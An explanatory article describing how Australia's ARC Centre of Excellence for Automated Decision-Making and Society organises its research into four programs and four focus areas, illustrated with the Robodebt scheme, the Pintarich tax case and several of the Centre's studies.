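# How the ADM+S Centre organises its research: the Data, Machines, Institutions and People programs and the four focus areas

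## The Centre and its view of automated decision-making as a sociotechnical system

The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) is an Australian research centre at RMIT University in Melbourne. Its researchers study what happens when organisations hand decisions, or parts of decisions, to computers. Examples include choosing posts for a social media feed, assessing welfare claims and reading medical scans. The Australian Research Council (ARC), a federal agency, provides most of the Centre's cash funding.

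The Centre organises its research by both program and focus area. The four research programs (Data, Machines, Institutions and People) each cover one element of an automated system, and the four focus areas (news and media, mobilities, health, and social services) each cover one field in which such systems operate.

### Founding, funding and size

The Australian government announced the Centre on 9 October 2019, according to *Cooperation with the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society*, a notice by the Hans-Bredow-Institut, one of the Centre's German partners. UNSW Sydney, a member university, put the Centre's total support at A$71.1 million, including A$31.8 million in federal money. Universities and partners such as Google Australia, Volvo and the Australian Red Cross promised the remaining A$39.3 million in funding and in-kind support.

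The government's grant register confirms the federal share. The Australian Research Council's *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2019) lists A$31,783,576. A July 2021 variation, also titled *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2021), lists A$34,961,933.60. The increase is exactly 10 per cent, the rate of Australia's goods and services tax, so the higher figure probably includes tax rather than new money.

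The Centre's funding now ends on 26 August 2027, according to the register, which lists an amended term starting on 27 August 2020. The ADM+S home page still gives the funding period as 2020 to 2026, matching the original grant term of 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2026. The Centre formally began work on 28 August 2020 on what its directors describe as a seven-year program.

Counts of the member universities differ for similar reasons. The home page refers to RMIT and eight others, while the Centre's *Annual Report 2025* lists eight in all: RMIT, Queensland University of Technology (QUT), Monash, Swinburne, Melbourne, Queensland, Sydney and New South Wales. The Centre calls these universities nodes. In 2025 it had 230 members and 20 partner organisations, including the public broadcaster ABC, the telecommunications company Telstra, the Australian Council of Social Service and the German research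 group AlgorithmWatch.

Its cash income that year was A$7.3 million, including A$5.5 million from the ARC. Most of the spending went on salaries. Universities and partners contributed another A$5.2 million in kind, mostly in staff time. Between 2020 and 2025, Centre staff won A$30.6 million in additional research income, nearly as much as the ARC grant.

### Automated decision-making and sociotechnical systems

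Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of computer systems, from rule-based programs to generative AI, to make decisions or shape the decisions people make. The Centre's director, Julian Thomas, describes it as relying on computers to "process data, make predictions, apply rules, choose actions and determine outcomes".

The breadth of the definition matters because much of the ADM that affects people's lives involves no AI. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from a Senate committee inquiry, states that ADM is older than AI and includes traditional rules-based systems, such as software that calculates a payment rate from a formula.

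A sociotechnical system is one whose behaviour depends on both its technology and the people, rules and organisations around it. The concept grew out of studies of industrial work. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute in London, published *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, a study of British mines that had mechanised the coal face. The new method split up small groups of miners that had done the whole job together, and assigned single tasks to separate shifts. Trist and Bamforth linked low productivity and strain among the miners to this change as well as to the equipment.

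The ADM+S Centre argues that automated decision-making systems "are not purely technological". They also include the data that make prediction possible, the institutions that set the rules, and the people who design, use and adapt the systems or live with the results. This general argument is hard to dispute, but its practical value depends on whether it helps investigators find causes they would miss by examining the software alone.

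### The grid of programs and focus areas

The four research programs follow from that list of elements. The focus areas cut across them, so the structure is a grid. For example, a study of how a welfare agency obtains and reuses tax records belongs to the Data program and the social services focus area. A study of how the same agency's clients deal with an online form belongs to the same focus area but to the People program. In the Centre's second phase, from 2024, large signature projects bring together researchers from several disciplines and universities across the programs and focus areas.

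Research across the grid draws on eleven disciplines. Computer science, data science, critical data studies and digital communications cover the technology and its uses, alongside law, regulatory theory, ethics, economics, anthropology, sociology and design. The Centre intends to produce new models for data practice and policy, the ethical design of machines, sustainable governance, and public engagement and trust. These correspond roughly, in order, to the Data, Machines, Institutions and People programs. The Centre's stated aim is to build the first comprehensive account of how ADM develops, where it spreads, how well it performs and what effects it has.

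The Centre gives three reasons for its choice of focus areas:

- Decision-making technologies are already in wide use there, and the use is well documented.
- The areas align closely with national research priorities.
- Governments and communities have long coordinated, regulated and pooled resources in these areas to manage major social risks, including risks to public health and welfare, mobility and democracy.

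The first two reasons are largely practical and would also fit other fields. Recruitment, which the Senate committee's chapter mentions as a use of ADM, has no focus area. The third reason matters more to the argument. Welfare, health care and public transport are large institutional systems that exist to reduce hazards for individuals. An untested technology can do particular damage there because the people it affects may have nothing else to fall back on.

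The Centre's annual report defines three adjectives that recur throughout its mission. Decision-making counts as responsible if it is "informed and alive to its social consequences", and as ethical if "clearly defined rules and principles" govern it. Inclusive decision-making must involve the public and bring broad social benefits. These working definitions leave a good deal open, especially the definition of "ethical", which does not specify which rules should govern a system or who should choose them. The Robodebt scheme illustrates why that gap matters.

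### Robodebt and the four elements

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme through which the Australian government tried to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The Department of Human Services (DHS) developed it, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaged income. UNSW Sydney had cited the scheme as an example of ADM in Australia a month earlier, when it announced the Centre.

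The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, delivered its report on 7 July 2023. The commission concluded that income averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the Social Security Act 1991.

Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* gives the Commission's account of the process. DHS obtained each benefit recipient's employer-reported income from the Australian Taxation Office. An automated system compared this with the income the recipient had declared to DHS. If the two differed, the recipient had to explain the difference online. If the recipient did not respond or could not explain it, the system divided the employer-reported income evenly across the fortnights under review. Wherever the averaged amount exceeded what the recipient could earn without losing benefit, DHS treated the resulting difference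 in benefit as a debt.

This example uses illustrative round numbers to show how a false debt arises. Suppose a benefit pays A$550 a fortnight, a recipient may earn A$100 a fortnight without penalty, and each further dollar of income reduces the benefit by 50 cents. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, A$26,000 in total, and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, and correctly declares that she has no income. However, her employer's return records the A$26,000 as income for the whole year.

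| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | None claimed | A$550 |
| Benefit due, using averaged income | None claimed | A$100 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | A$0 | A$450 |

Averaging gives her A$1,000 of income in every fortnight. That is A$900 above the threshold, so her benefit falls by A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$5,850, although she actually owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435. The errors in the two halves of the year do not offset each other, because she claimed no benefit while she was working.

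Averaging would have done no harm to someone who earned the same amount every fortnight. It could also have produced the right answer for this woman if the employer had recorded the correct dates of employment. But irregular work alone could create a false debt, even for people who claimed all year. At the same rates, a person who earned A$2,000 every second fortnight and nothing in between, and declared all of it, would appear to owe A$4,550.

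Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University who analysed the scheme's data for the Commission, identified this comparison of averaged with reported income as a key flaw. He recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* that he had warned about it in 2017. DHS had evidence even earlier, from a 2014 analysis in which just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023). The government eventually reimbursed A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

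The Commission's findings are sorted below by the Centre's four programs only to illustrate how the programs divide a problem. The Commission did not arrange them this way.

Researchers on data would begin with the tax records. Employers reported income by employment period or by year, while the law set benefits by the fortnight. The annual total could not show when a person had earned the money. DHS still treated it as the primary source of income information, even where neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. The Commission also saw a serious question about whether the Taxation Office could lawfully disclose the records for this purpose.

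The Machines program would study the software, which was simple by current standards. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of it as a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". A whistle-blower inside the welfare agency also reported faults, such as counting the same income twice after misidentifying an employer. But the central error, averaging, was a design choice that the software carried out as intended. Because the software's own rules were clearly defined, the Centre's definition of "ethical" works only if the rules it refers to include the law and principles that govern the software.

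The Institutions program covers law and oversight. In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that debts derived from averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not explicitly mention averaging and said there would be "no change to how income is assessed". When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, the Department of Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice and then gave a false account of how DHS had responded to it. In March 2017 a tribunal found averaging unlawful in an individual case, but DHS did not appeal and continued to use averaging.

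For the People program, the main change was that recipients had to disprove the debt calculation, sometimes for work they had done five years before. Previously, compliance officers had examined files and sought information from employers. In the 2015 pilot, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond to DHS's attempts to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed, so people often received an averaged debt because they had not replied. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department a year later. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission as saying that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts in the online phase. The Commission was aware of a number of people who died by suicide after DHS had raised alleged debts against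 them.

The remedies were spread just as widely. Two of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) appear under automated decision-making and two under data-matching, while thirteen concern lawyers and legal services. This partly reflects the Commission's task, which was to establish how officials and ministers had created the scheme and handled warnings about it.

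The history of averaging is better evidence for the sociotechnical view. Before Robodebt, DHS seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information that supported the result. The Commission considered that use legitimate. From July 2015, a year before the online system went live, DHS used averaging far more often in a manual version of the scheme. In early 2017, the responsible minister had DHS restore a manual step before it calculated an averaged debt. DHS continued to use averaging as a basis for debts for more than two years afterwards, because it had not changed what evidence it accepted or how it read the law.

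## The four research programs: Data, Machines, Institutions and People

The four programs differ in subject, discipline and method. Researchers in each program group their projects into workstreams, each focused on a difficult conceptual, practical or methodological problem. Some projects fall under more than one program. The project *Automated informality*, which falls under all four, maps small, unregulated businesses that exploit automated systems, such as click farms selling fake engagement on social media.

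### Data

ADM+S defines the Data program's remit as how data are "imagined, constructed, collected, ordered, stored, circulated, and deployed" in automated systems. The first two verbs are important because someone has to decide what is worth recording, and in which categories, before a computer can process anything. A typical question for the program is how organisations come to hold data in one form rather than another. Robodebt, for example, went wrong partly because employers' records did not show when people had earned their money.

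The Data program pairs data science with critical data studies, a field that examines the assumptions and interests behind data. ADM+S gives examples that show why it wants both. Driverless vehicles failed to recognise kangaroos because their European designers had trained them on animals such as moose, a problem that better training data could fix. In another case, a company that markets facial recognition to police collected photographs people had posted online for social purposes. The objection in that case is to the use of the photographs, so better data would not help.

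Researchers in three workstreams investigate surveillance and social sorting (the use of data to divide people into groups that organisations then treat differently), develop methods for public oversight of platforms, and work with partners on better ways to curate and share information.

Kelly Lewis of Monash University leads a project on online insurance pricing, with the consumer group CHOICE and the Consumer Policy Research Centre as partners. According to ADM+S, the researchers are investigating whether pricing algorithms produce unfair outcomes for some groups through price discrimination and proxy discrimination. The Centre lists the project as active and gives no findings.

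Price discrimination means charging customers different prices for reasons other than the cost of serving them. Proxy discrimination means relying on a neutral-looking detail, such as a postcode, that stands in for a characteristic such as ethnicity. Suppose an insurer quotes A$1,200 for a policy in one suburb and A$900 for the same cover in another. If it expects claims to average A$1,000 in the first suburb and A$750 in the second, the mark-up is 20 per cent in both, and the price difference reflects the difference in risk. If it expects A$750 in both, customers in the first suburb pay a mark-up of 60 per cent, which is price discrimination. Either case could also involve proxy discrimination if most people in the first suburb belong to one ethnic group.

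Outsiders will find this hard to test. They can request quotes for invented customers who differ in one detail and see whether the price changes. But quotes do not show the claims an insurer expects to pay, so a price gap alone cannot show whether the insurer is charging for risk or for something else.

In a completed Data project, researchers at Swinburne worked with Brimbank City Council in Melbourne on rules for using machine vision systems mounted on garbage trucks to spot roadside maintenance problems. Their governance framework, published in 2023, turns general principles of responsible AI into management processes and an action plan for a local council. The Centre describes how the partners designed the framework but gives no evidence of how the council has used it.

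### Machines

ADM+S uses "machines" to mean arrangements of software, rules, protocols and devices that acquire, manage and process data. The Machines program began with search engines, risk profiling systems, recommendation systems and smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically when its conditions are met). The researchers also planned to classify decision-making machines so they could measure how far automation had spread and how much it varied.

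Much of the work is computer science, but the central question is how explanation, fairness and accountability should enter the design of a system. Asking for "fairness" in general gives a designer little guidance, because definitions of fairness can conflict. Small, Sokol and colleagues examined one such conflict in *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023), which ADM+S lists under its Transparent Machines project.

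Equalised odds requires a system to make each type of error at the same rate for different groups. One way to meet this standard is to randomise some outcomes. Suppose a lender rejects every applicant who scores below 50 and approves everyone above 70. To equalise error rates between groups, it approves 40 per cent of those in between at random. An applicant who scores 49 then has no chance of a loan, while one who scores 51 has a 40 per cent chance, although the two are almost identical. Small, Sokol and colleagues propose replacing the sudden jump with a gradual rise in the probability of approval, within limits that keep the treatment of groups fair.

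Explanation raises a different difficulty, which is that people may misread an explanation they find easy to follow. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehension is a double-edged sword*, tested this in an online study with 200 participants. They compared four kinds of explanation:

- a description of the model's architecture
- a picture of its decision surface, which maps combinations of inputs to outcomes
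- a counterfactual, which gives a change that would have reversed the outcome
- a ranking of the features that most influenced the model

The researchers tested whether participants understood what each explanation stated and recognised what it left unspecified. For example, an explanation that ranks income as the most important factor in a loan decision does not show how much extra income would have secured the loan.

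Participants readily understood the feature rankings and decision-surface pictures, but they also over-interpreted these explanations most. Their confidence was well judged when they answered from information in the explanation, but they tended to be overconfident when they misinterpreted it.

This is a problem for anyone who evaluates explanations by asking users whether they understood them, because that test would favour the kinds that Xuan and colleagues found most likely to mislead. A designer could instead state what an explanation leaves out, or test users on its limits as well as its content. The study is weaker evidence about what people do after receiving an explanation. Someone who has lost a benefit has more reason than a participant in an online study to scrutinise the explanation, and also more reason to interpret it hopefully.

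### Institutions

Many proposals for regulating AI require an explanation or a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what a system does. Researchers in the Institutions program study where such rules come from and whether they work. ADM+S says the program examines how law and social norms shape automated tools, and how automation changes institutions. The program draws on law, regulatory theory, communications and the economics of innovation.

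The Institutions program defines institutions to include ethical standards, market design, contracts, terms of use, and technical protocols and standards, as well as courts and parliaments. Melbourne Law School's *Governing ADM Use*, which describes a project led by Christine Parker, mentions one of the program's workstreams, "Sustainable Governance: Democracy, Sustainability and Personality". Her team looked beyond privacy and defamation, the usual subjects of technology law, to consumer protection, workplace safety, environmental duties and corporate governance. ADM+S's *Governing ADM Use* calls this an "umbrella" project meant to seed the whole program. The project covers government's own use of automation, government regulation of business use, and where rules on automation meet other areas of law.

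Another project, led by Jake Goldenfein at the University of Melbourne and shared with the Machines program, is about who is responsible for decisions. ADM+S warns that a human in the loop can simply rubber-stamp decisions, which shifts accountability away from the people who designed the process. The researchers are also investigating what counts as a decision when humans, machines and organisations each perform part of it.

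The question has legal consequences in Australia, because people can often challenge a government action in court only if it is a "decision". In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Full Court of the Federal Court considered whether a computer-generated letter was one. A tax officer had entered details into a template to produce a letter to a taxpayer who owed tax and interest. The letter said the Australian Taxation Office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. The taxpayer paid, but the office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

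The taxpayer argued that the letter recorded a decision to waive the remaining interest. The judges rejected this argument by two to one. The majority held that a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter was an outward expression, but the officer had never concluded that the office should waive the interest.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He reasoned that automated systems were already producing outcomes without the human thought the law had traditionally expected, and that the legal idea of a decision had to adapt. He gave more weight to the circumstances in which the letter was made and sent than to what the officer had privately intended.

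Both views are reasonable. The majority's test protects public revenue from a badly worded template, but it also lets an agency disown a letter that someone has relied on, and it fits poorly when no official has considered the outcome. Parliament can avoid the difficulty by statute, as in social security law, which treats a decision made by an approved computer program as the decision of the department's head. This ensures that there is a decision to review, but doesn't establish who, if anyone, considered the facts.

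Regulators also need to know where automated systems are in use. The Centre and the New South Wales Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about government, set out to map these systems across the state's agencies and local councils. ADM+S describes this as the first attempt at systematic mapping in any Australian jurisdiction. Paul Henman and Lyndal Sleep led the first stage, which used questionnaires and targeted interviews. Kimberlee Weatherall and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino led an analysis of the systems in use or planned and their risks.

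The mapping identified more than 270 systems, according to ADM+S. This figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because the method relies on officials to recognise and report their own systems. An official might well report a new AI tool but overlook an old program that applies a payment formula. The total also counts every system equally, though some may affect many more people than others. It is still a useful starting point for oversight. The researchers presented their findings at the first hearing of the state's AI inquiry in March 2024.

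### People

The People program draws mainly on anthropology, sociology, and media and communication studies. Its researchers examine how people make, operate and reinvent automated tools, how human and automated decisions relate, and how inequality shapes the way systems are designed and used. The Centre's outline of the program, *People*, warns against treating people simply as users or consumers. A welfare recipient who receives an automated debt notice, for example, may never have chosen to use the system that produced it.

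The program's methods include design, the arts and documentary film. These suit research into how people imagine or resist automation, which a survey with fixed answers can easily miss. Researchers need other methods to estimate how many people face a particular disadvantage.

The Australian Digital Inclusion Index provides that kind of evidence. The Centre's listing does not assign the Index to any program, although it places a related study of First Nations Australians under People. The Index uses responses to the Australian Internet Usage Survey to measure access to networks and devices, affordability, and digital ability. The 2025 edition classed about one in five people as excluded or highly excluded. Almost half of respondents had recently used generative AI.

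A general national survey can easily miss people in remote communities, so the Centre gathers additional data on First Nations Australians. For the 2025 Index, according to ADM+S's *Measuring Digital Inclusion for First Nations Australians*, this came from:

| Setting | Method | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Regional and urban sites | Face to face | 1,360 |
| Survey panel | Online and phone | 630 |
| 11 remote communities | With local First Nations co-researchers | 807 |

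Another 729 surveys, from ten regional sites, were not available in time for the Index. The researchers weight the responses and combine them with the national data to compare First Nations people with other Australians. Governments can use the comparison directly, because a national target calls for equal levels of digital inclusion by 2026.

The Centre's directors report that the adoption of generative AI generally follows existing social and economic inequalities and may deepen them in some cases. Surveys can establish that adoption follows these inequalities, but it is harder to show that it deepens them. If successive surveys showed the gap between groups widening, the cause could be something else, such as rising internet prices.

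The Index can indicate who would struggle to respond to an automated decision. Robodebt's online process, for example, would have been hardest for people with poor connections or little digital experience. But digital inclusion is not a measure of how automated decisions affect people, since someone who never goes online can still be subject to one.

### Where the programs overlap

The programs' definitions overlap more than their names suggest. The Institutions program counts technologies and technical protocols, such as blockchains, as institutions. The Machines program includes rules and protocols in its definition of a machine. A smart contract is both software, usually run on a blockchain, and an agreement between parties, so it belongs to both programs.

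Some technologies can reasonably be called institutions. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software can regulate behaviour much as law does, by making some actions possible and others impossible. An online form that rejects late claims in effect sets a deadline, whatever the legislation provides. But if every technology that constrains people is an institution, the term no longer distinguishes the Institutions program from the Machines program.

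The other definitions overlap in similar ways. Under the Centre's definition, machines collect and manage data, which is also the Data program's subject. The People program covers the relationship between human and automated decisions, but the project on responsibility for decisions belongs to Institutions and Machines. The Centre placed the Brimbank project under Data, although the project produced rules for a machine vision system.

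In its overview of the programs, the ADM+S Centre says that the elements of an automated system "combine and interact". This explains why the programs overlap, but not how to decide where a project belongs. The programs make more sense as sets of questions than as separate collections of objects. For example, a Machines researcher might test whether a smart contract's code does what the parties intended, while an Institutions researcher might examine whether a court could reverse the payment.

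The same approach shows why the programs need each other's results. A lawyer in the Institutions program might recommend that agencies explain every automated decision in terms the public can understand. Xuan and colleagues' experiment suggests that this rule could leave people confidently wrong about why they were refused unless agencies also had to say what each explanation does not cover.

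## The four focus areas: news and media, mobilities, social services and health

The focus areas give researchers in the four programs real systems to study, such as a search engine or a disability agency's planning tool. They also bring in outside organisations. ADM+S calls close collaboration with partners the areas' "hallmark". The table outlines the Centre's view of each area, with examples of related partners and collaborators.

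| Focus area | What it covers | Possible benefits | Main risks | Partners and collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and media | Search engines, personalised feeds, content moderation, automated advertising | New reporting methods, better audience data | Misinformation, damage to democracy and social cohesion | ABC, AlgorithmWatch, Hans-Bredow-Institut |
| Mobilities | Transport, navigation, energy and migration systems | Efficiency, easier access | Inequity | Volvo Cars, Halmstad University |
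| Social services | Income support, disability, child protection, criminal justice | Efficiency, fewer human errors, personalised services | Surveillance and control of disadvantaged people | Telstra, Australian Red Cross, Economic Justice Australia |
| Health | Diagnosis, monitoring, prediction, treatment | Wider access, more personally tailored care | Deeper health inequalities, loss of trust | Bendigo Health, Consumers Health Forum of Australia |

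### News and media

Outsiders cannot inspect the rules inside a commercial search engine or social media feed, so researchers in this area often record what the systems show people. The Australian Search Experience does this for search. Its researchers presented early findings at the area's 2021 symposium, which also launched the Australian Ad Observatory. In *Tackling the challenges of automation, algorithms and AI in news and media* (Nickels, 2021), Axel Bruns, then the area's leader, says both projects make it clearer how platforms decide what different Australians see.

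One concern behind such research is that search engines may give people results that suit their existing views. In 2011 the American activist Eli Pariser popularised the term "filter bubble" for this effect. To test for it, researchers need to compare the results different people get for the same search.

Phase 1 of the project began in late July 2021. Volunteers installed a browser extension that ran a set list of queries at regular intervals on Google's search services and YouTube, then sent the results to the researchers. This is a form of data donation, in which volunteers give researchers a record of what a platform showed them or holds about them. Because every participant's browser sent the same queries, differences in the results could reflect factors such as the user's location, their past activity or the time of the search, but not the wording of the query.

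Over 12 months the researchers collected more than 350 million results from more than 1,000 participants. According to ADM+S, the major search engines personalised the results of generic queries very little, and mostly to suit the user's location.

This finding is less conclusive than the number of results makes it look. The researchers have roughly 350,000 results per participant, which is a very detailed record of a fairly small group. People who volunteer to install research software may also be more interested in technology, or more trusting of universities, than other Australians, and collecting more results from the same people does not correct for this.

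Using volunteers is a particular problem when a study finds little or no difference between users. One clear case is enough to show that personalisation happens, but showing that it is rare requires a sample that includes the people most likely to experience it. If a search engine treated one user in 500 differently, a random sample of 1,000 people would include none of those users about 13 per cent of the time. A volunteer sample would miss them all more often if they were less willing than others to sign up.

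Even so, phase 1 is good evidence against the simplest version of the filter bubble, in which ordinary users routinely get very different answers to the same question. We can learn much less from it about people who ask different questions. Someone curious about electric cars might search for "electric car running costs", while a sceptic might search for "electric car battery fires". They would see different pages even if the search engine had no data on either of them.

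This is why the researchers vary the queries in phase 2. They are studying how people from different demographic groups word their searches, and using AI to simulate a wider range of queries on controversial topics. They also have ethics approval to use posts from open online forums to reproduce how particular communities look for information. Planned case studies include reproductive health, electric vehicles and conspiracy theories.

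ADM+S presents phase 2 partly as a response to the puzzle that phase 1 found little personalisation, even though partisanship is widespread and many partisans use search engines to check facts. This is a good reason to study queries, but it is not evidence that search engines make people more partisan, since people may form their views elsewhere and then choose search terms to match.

A language model can simulate thousands of plausible queries, but they may not resemble what people in a given group would type. The researchers acknowledge that validating the simulated queries remains complex, and they have planned a large user study of how people seek information. Meanwhile, search engines increasingly put AI-written summaries in their results, and more applications now send queries on their own, so the project has to study results and users that are both changing.

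### Mobilities

The Centre used to call the mobilities focus area "transport and mobilities". ADM+S now defines the area's fields as transport, energy and migration, and describes its concern as the movement of "humans, animals and resources". Energy and migration fit this broader idea of movement because energy systems move a resource and migration services affect who can move between countries.

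Transport and energy also overlap, because electric cars draw power from the grid. At the 2024 symposium, Lihuan Li of UNSW shared a People's Choice award for work on electric vehicle charging in New South Wales (ADM+S, 2024). Migration fits less well, because an automated visa assessment is more like a welfare assessment than a traffic forecast. Both assessments apply eligibility rules to a person's circumstances.

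XXLTraffic, a public dataset from Du Yin, Flora Salim and colleagues at UNSW, is an example of the area's technical work. It contains more than two decades of traffic data from Los Angeles and New South Wales. The researchers built it because most traffic datasets cover too short a period to show how forecasting models perform when a road network changes.

In a conventional test, a model receives recent traffic readings and predicts the next ones. This suits a navigation service that predicts whether a road will be congested in half an hour. XXLTraffic also allows tests with a long gap between the data a model receives and the period it predicts. A model might receive traffic data from one year and forecast traffic a year or more later. In the meantime, a new motorway may have opened or a large employer may have moved.

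Most of the models the researchers tested struggled across these long gaps. This is a useful warning for governments, because a supplier could truthfully report high accuracy on short forecasts for a model that is poor at long-term planning. The same models may still be good at their usual task. The result also does not show how much harm a wrong forecast would do, which depends on whether a government uses it to adjust traffic lights or to decide where to build a road.

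Traffic counts also leave out much of what the mobilities area covers. For the film *AI in the Street: Drone Observatory* (2024), directed by Thao Phan and Jeni Lee, researchers asked residents of Logan, a city south of Brisbane, about drone deliveries. Some small business owners said they felt like test subjects in a large technological experiment.

Salim and Sarah Pink of Monash University, the area's co-leaders, tried to bring these kinds of research together at the 2024 symposium. Salim said they grouped papers by theme, so that each session combined humanities and social science research with computer science and engineering. The themes included privacy and accountability, accessibility and inclusion, and system deployment.

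### Social services

Advocates of automation in social services argue that it reduces human error and bias and lets agencies tailor support. ADM+S warns that social services are often a testing ground for new digital technology, even though their users include some of the most disadvantaged people in the country.

Paul Henman and colleagues designed the Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit with human services professionals. It helps organisations consider how their algorithmic systems might cause clients new trauma or revive existing trauma, and then how they could make their digital tools safer. Trauma-informed practice starts from the assumption that many clients have experienced violence, abuse or other serious harm, and that a service can make the effects worse.

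An ordinary accuracy test might miss harm that software could cause. Suppose a welfare agency's software finds two addresses for a client and automatically sends a letter to both. The software has correctly detected the mismatch, but if the client has left a violent partner, the partner could learn from the letter that she has moved and is claiming a benefit. The agency could reduce the danger by letting clients mark an address as unsafe, or by requiring a staff member to check before the letter goes out.

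In 2025 Centre researchers held workshops on the toolkit with several organisations, including UnitingCare, the Queensland Council of Social Service and Services Australia, the federal agency that pays benefits. The workshops suggest that organisations are interested in the toolkit, but they don't show that any has changed a system. The toolkit also works only if managers are willing to act on what they find. Robodebt went ahead despite internal legal advice against it, so a better assessment might not have stopped it.

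Another tool, Mortar, is a desktop application for lawyers who help people in disputes with the welfare system. These cases can involve large volumes of documents from Centrelink, the Services Australia program that handles welfare payments, and Mortar helps lawyers manage, analyse and navigate them. The researchers designed and piloted it with welfare rights lawyers, advocacy groups and people who use social services.

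The Centre's work on disability concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disability. Participants receive a plan with a budget, so the way that budget is set greatly affects the help they get. An automated planning tool can estimate a typical budget from details such as a person's age, type of disability and level of function. This may make plans more consistent, but two people with the same details may need very different amounts of paid help if one lives with family and the other lives alone.

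The documentary *I Am Not a Number* follows seven people affected by automated support planning. Jeni Lee directed it in collaboration with the researcher Georgia van Toorn, and it premiered on the streaming service SBS On Demand in May 2025. According to ADM+S, the film shows how rigid digital systems can fail to meet diverse needs and sometimes cause significant harm.

The film-makers consulted ROBONDIS activists, and seven people cannot represent everyone in the scheme. The film therefore cannot show how often automated planning goes wrong, or whether human planners working alone would do better. It is useful as evidence of how a budget that looks reasonable on paper can fail in someone's daily life.

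### Health

In health, ADM+S describes attempts to use automation to reach more patients, but warns that it could further marginalise people with disabilities or stigmatised conditions. For example, a patient who fears that others will learn about their diagnosis may avoid an online service that asks for too much personal information.

Sexual and reproductive health services now use telehealth, online testing for sexually transmitted infections, and health promotion on social media. Kath Albury, Samantha Mannix and Caitlin Learmonth developed the website *Digital and Data Capabilities for Sexual and Reproductive Health* (2025), which offers models and checklists to help these organisations and their staff adopt digital technology.

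The focus on staff is sensible because clinics often rely on systems that outside companies control. A clinic that promotes testing on social media, for instance, depends on the platform's moderation software, which may misclassify health information as sexual content. Staff who understand this can plan another way to reach patients. But a checklist cannot change the platform's rules, and better-prepared staff do not guarantee that more patients will receive care.

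Patients also look for health information outside clinics. In January 2025, Ashwin Nagappa and Dominique Carlon gave a webinar for a program that trains HIV service workers, on the topic of AI-generated search summaries. Nagappa also works on the Australian Search Experience, so the webinar brought research on search engines to health workers. The annual report's account of social services includes the National Association of People with HIV Australia, which works with the Centre, another sign that the focus areas overlap.

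Developers of fall detectors for older people may rely on data from simulated falls, because they cannot ask frail people to fall. The art collective Machine Listening, whose members include Centre researchers, used a Belgian dataset of simulated falls in *55 falls/Ambient Assisted Living*, an installation shown in Melbourne in 2025. The work shows young people acting out the falls of elderly people, while AI-generated figures hesitate and never quite fall.

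A fall detector trained on healthy young people throwing themselves to the floor might not recognise an old man slowly sliding from a chair. The installation raises this possibility but does not test it. To find out, developers would need to compare a detector's performance on simulated falls with its performance on recordings of real ones.

For 2026 the Centre widened the subject of health to include ecosystems. ADM+S scheduled a symposium called "Automated Human and Planetary Health" for 27 to 29 October at Monash University's Caulfield campus. The symposium was to cover the use of automated systems to monitor animals, plants, air, water and soil, as well as the environmental impact of digital infrastructure, including carbon emissions, water consumption and electronic waste.

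The symposium's theme partly reflects who organised it. Deborah Lupton leads the Health focus area, according to UNSW, and also co-leads the Centre's project on automated systems and ecosystems. According to the annual report, that project's team was assigned to lead the symposium's curation.

The wider definition makes it easier to notice harms outside the hospital. An AI system that reads scans may help the hospital's patients while the data centre that runs it draws on another community's water supply. But the definition also groups subjects that need very different expertise. A specialist in medical diagnosis may know little about monitoring soil, even if both fields use similar software.

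### Focus years and symposia

The Centre's annual symposium now concentrates on one focus area at a time. The rotation took a few years to settle:

| Year | Symposium theme |
|---|---|
| 2021 | News and media |
| 2022 | Automated societies |
| 2023 | News and media |
| 2024 | Mobilities |
| 2025 | Social services |
| 2026 | Human and planetary health |

According to *ADM+S Hosts 2022 Symposium on Automated Societies* (Dela Cruz, 2022), the 2022 event had a general theme and attracted more than 200 attendees. *2023 ADM+S Symposium to highlight latest research in AI and automation* (Nickels, 2023) announced a return to news and media, which began a four-year sequence in which each area had one turn. The Centre's funding ends in August 2027, which leaves no time for a second full cycle.

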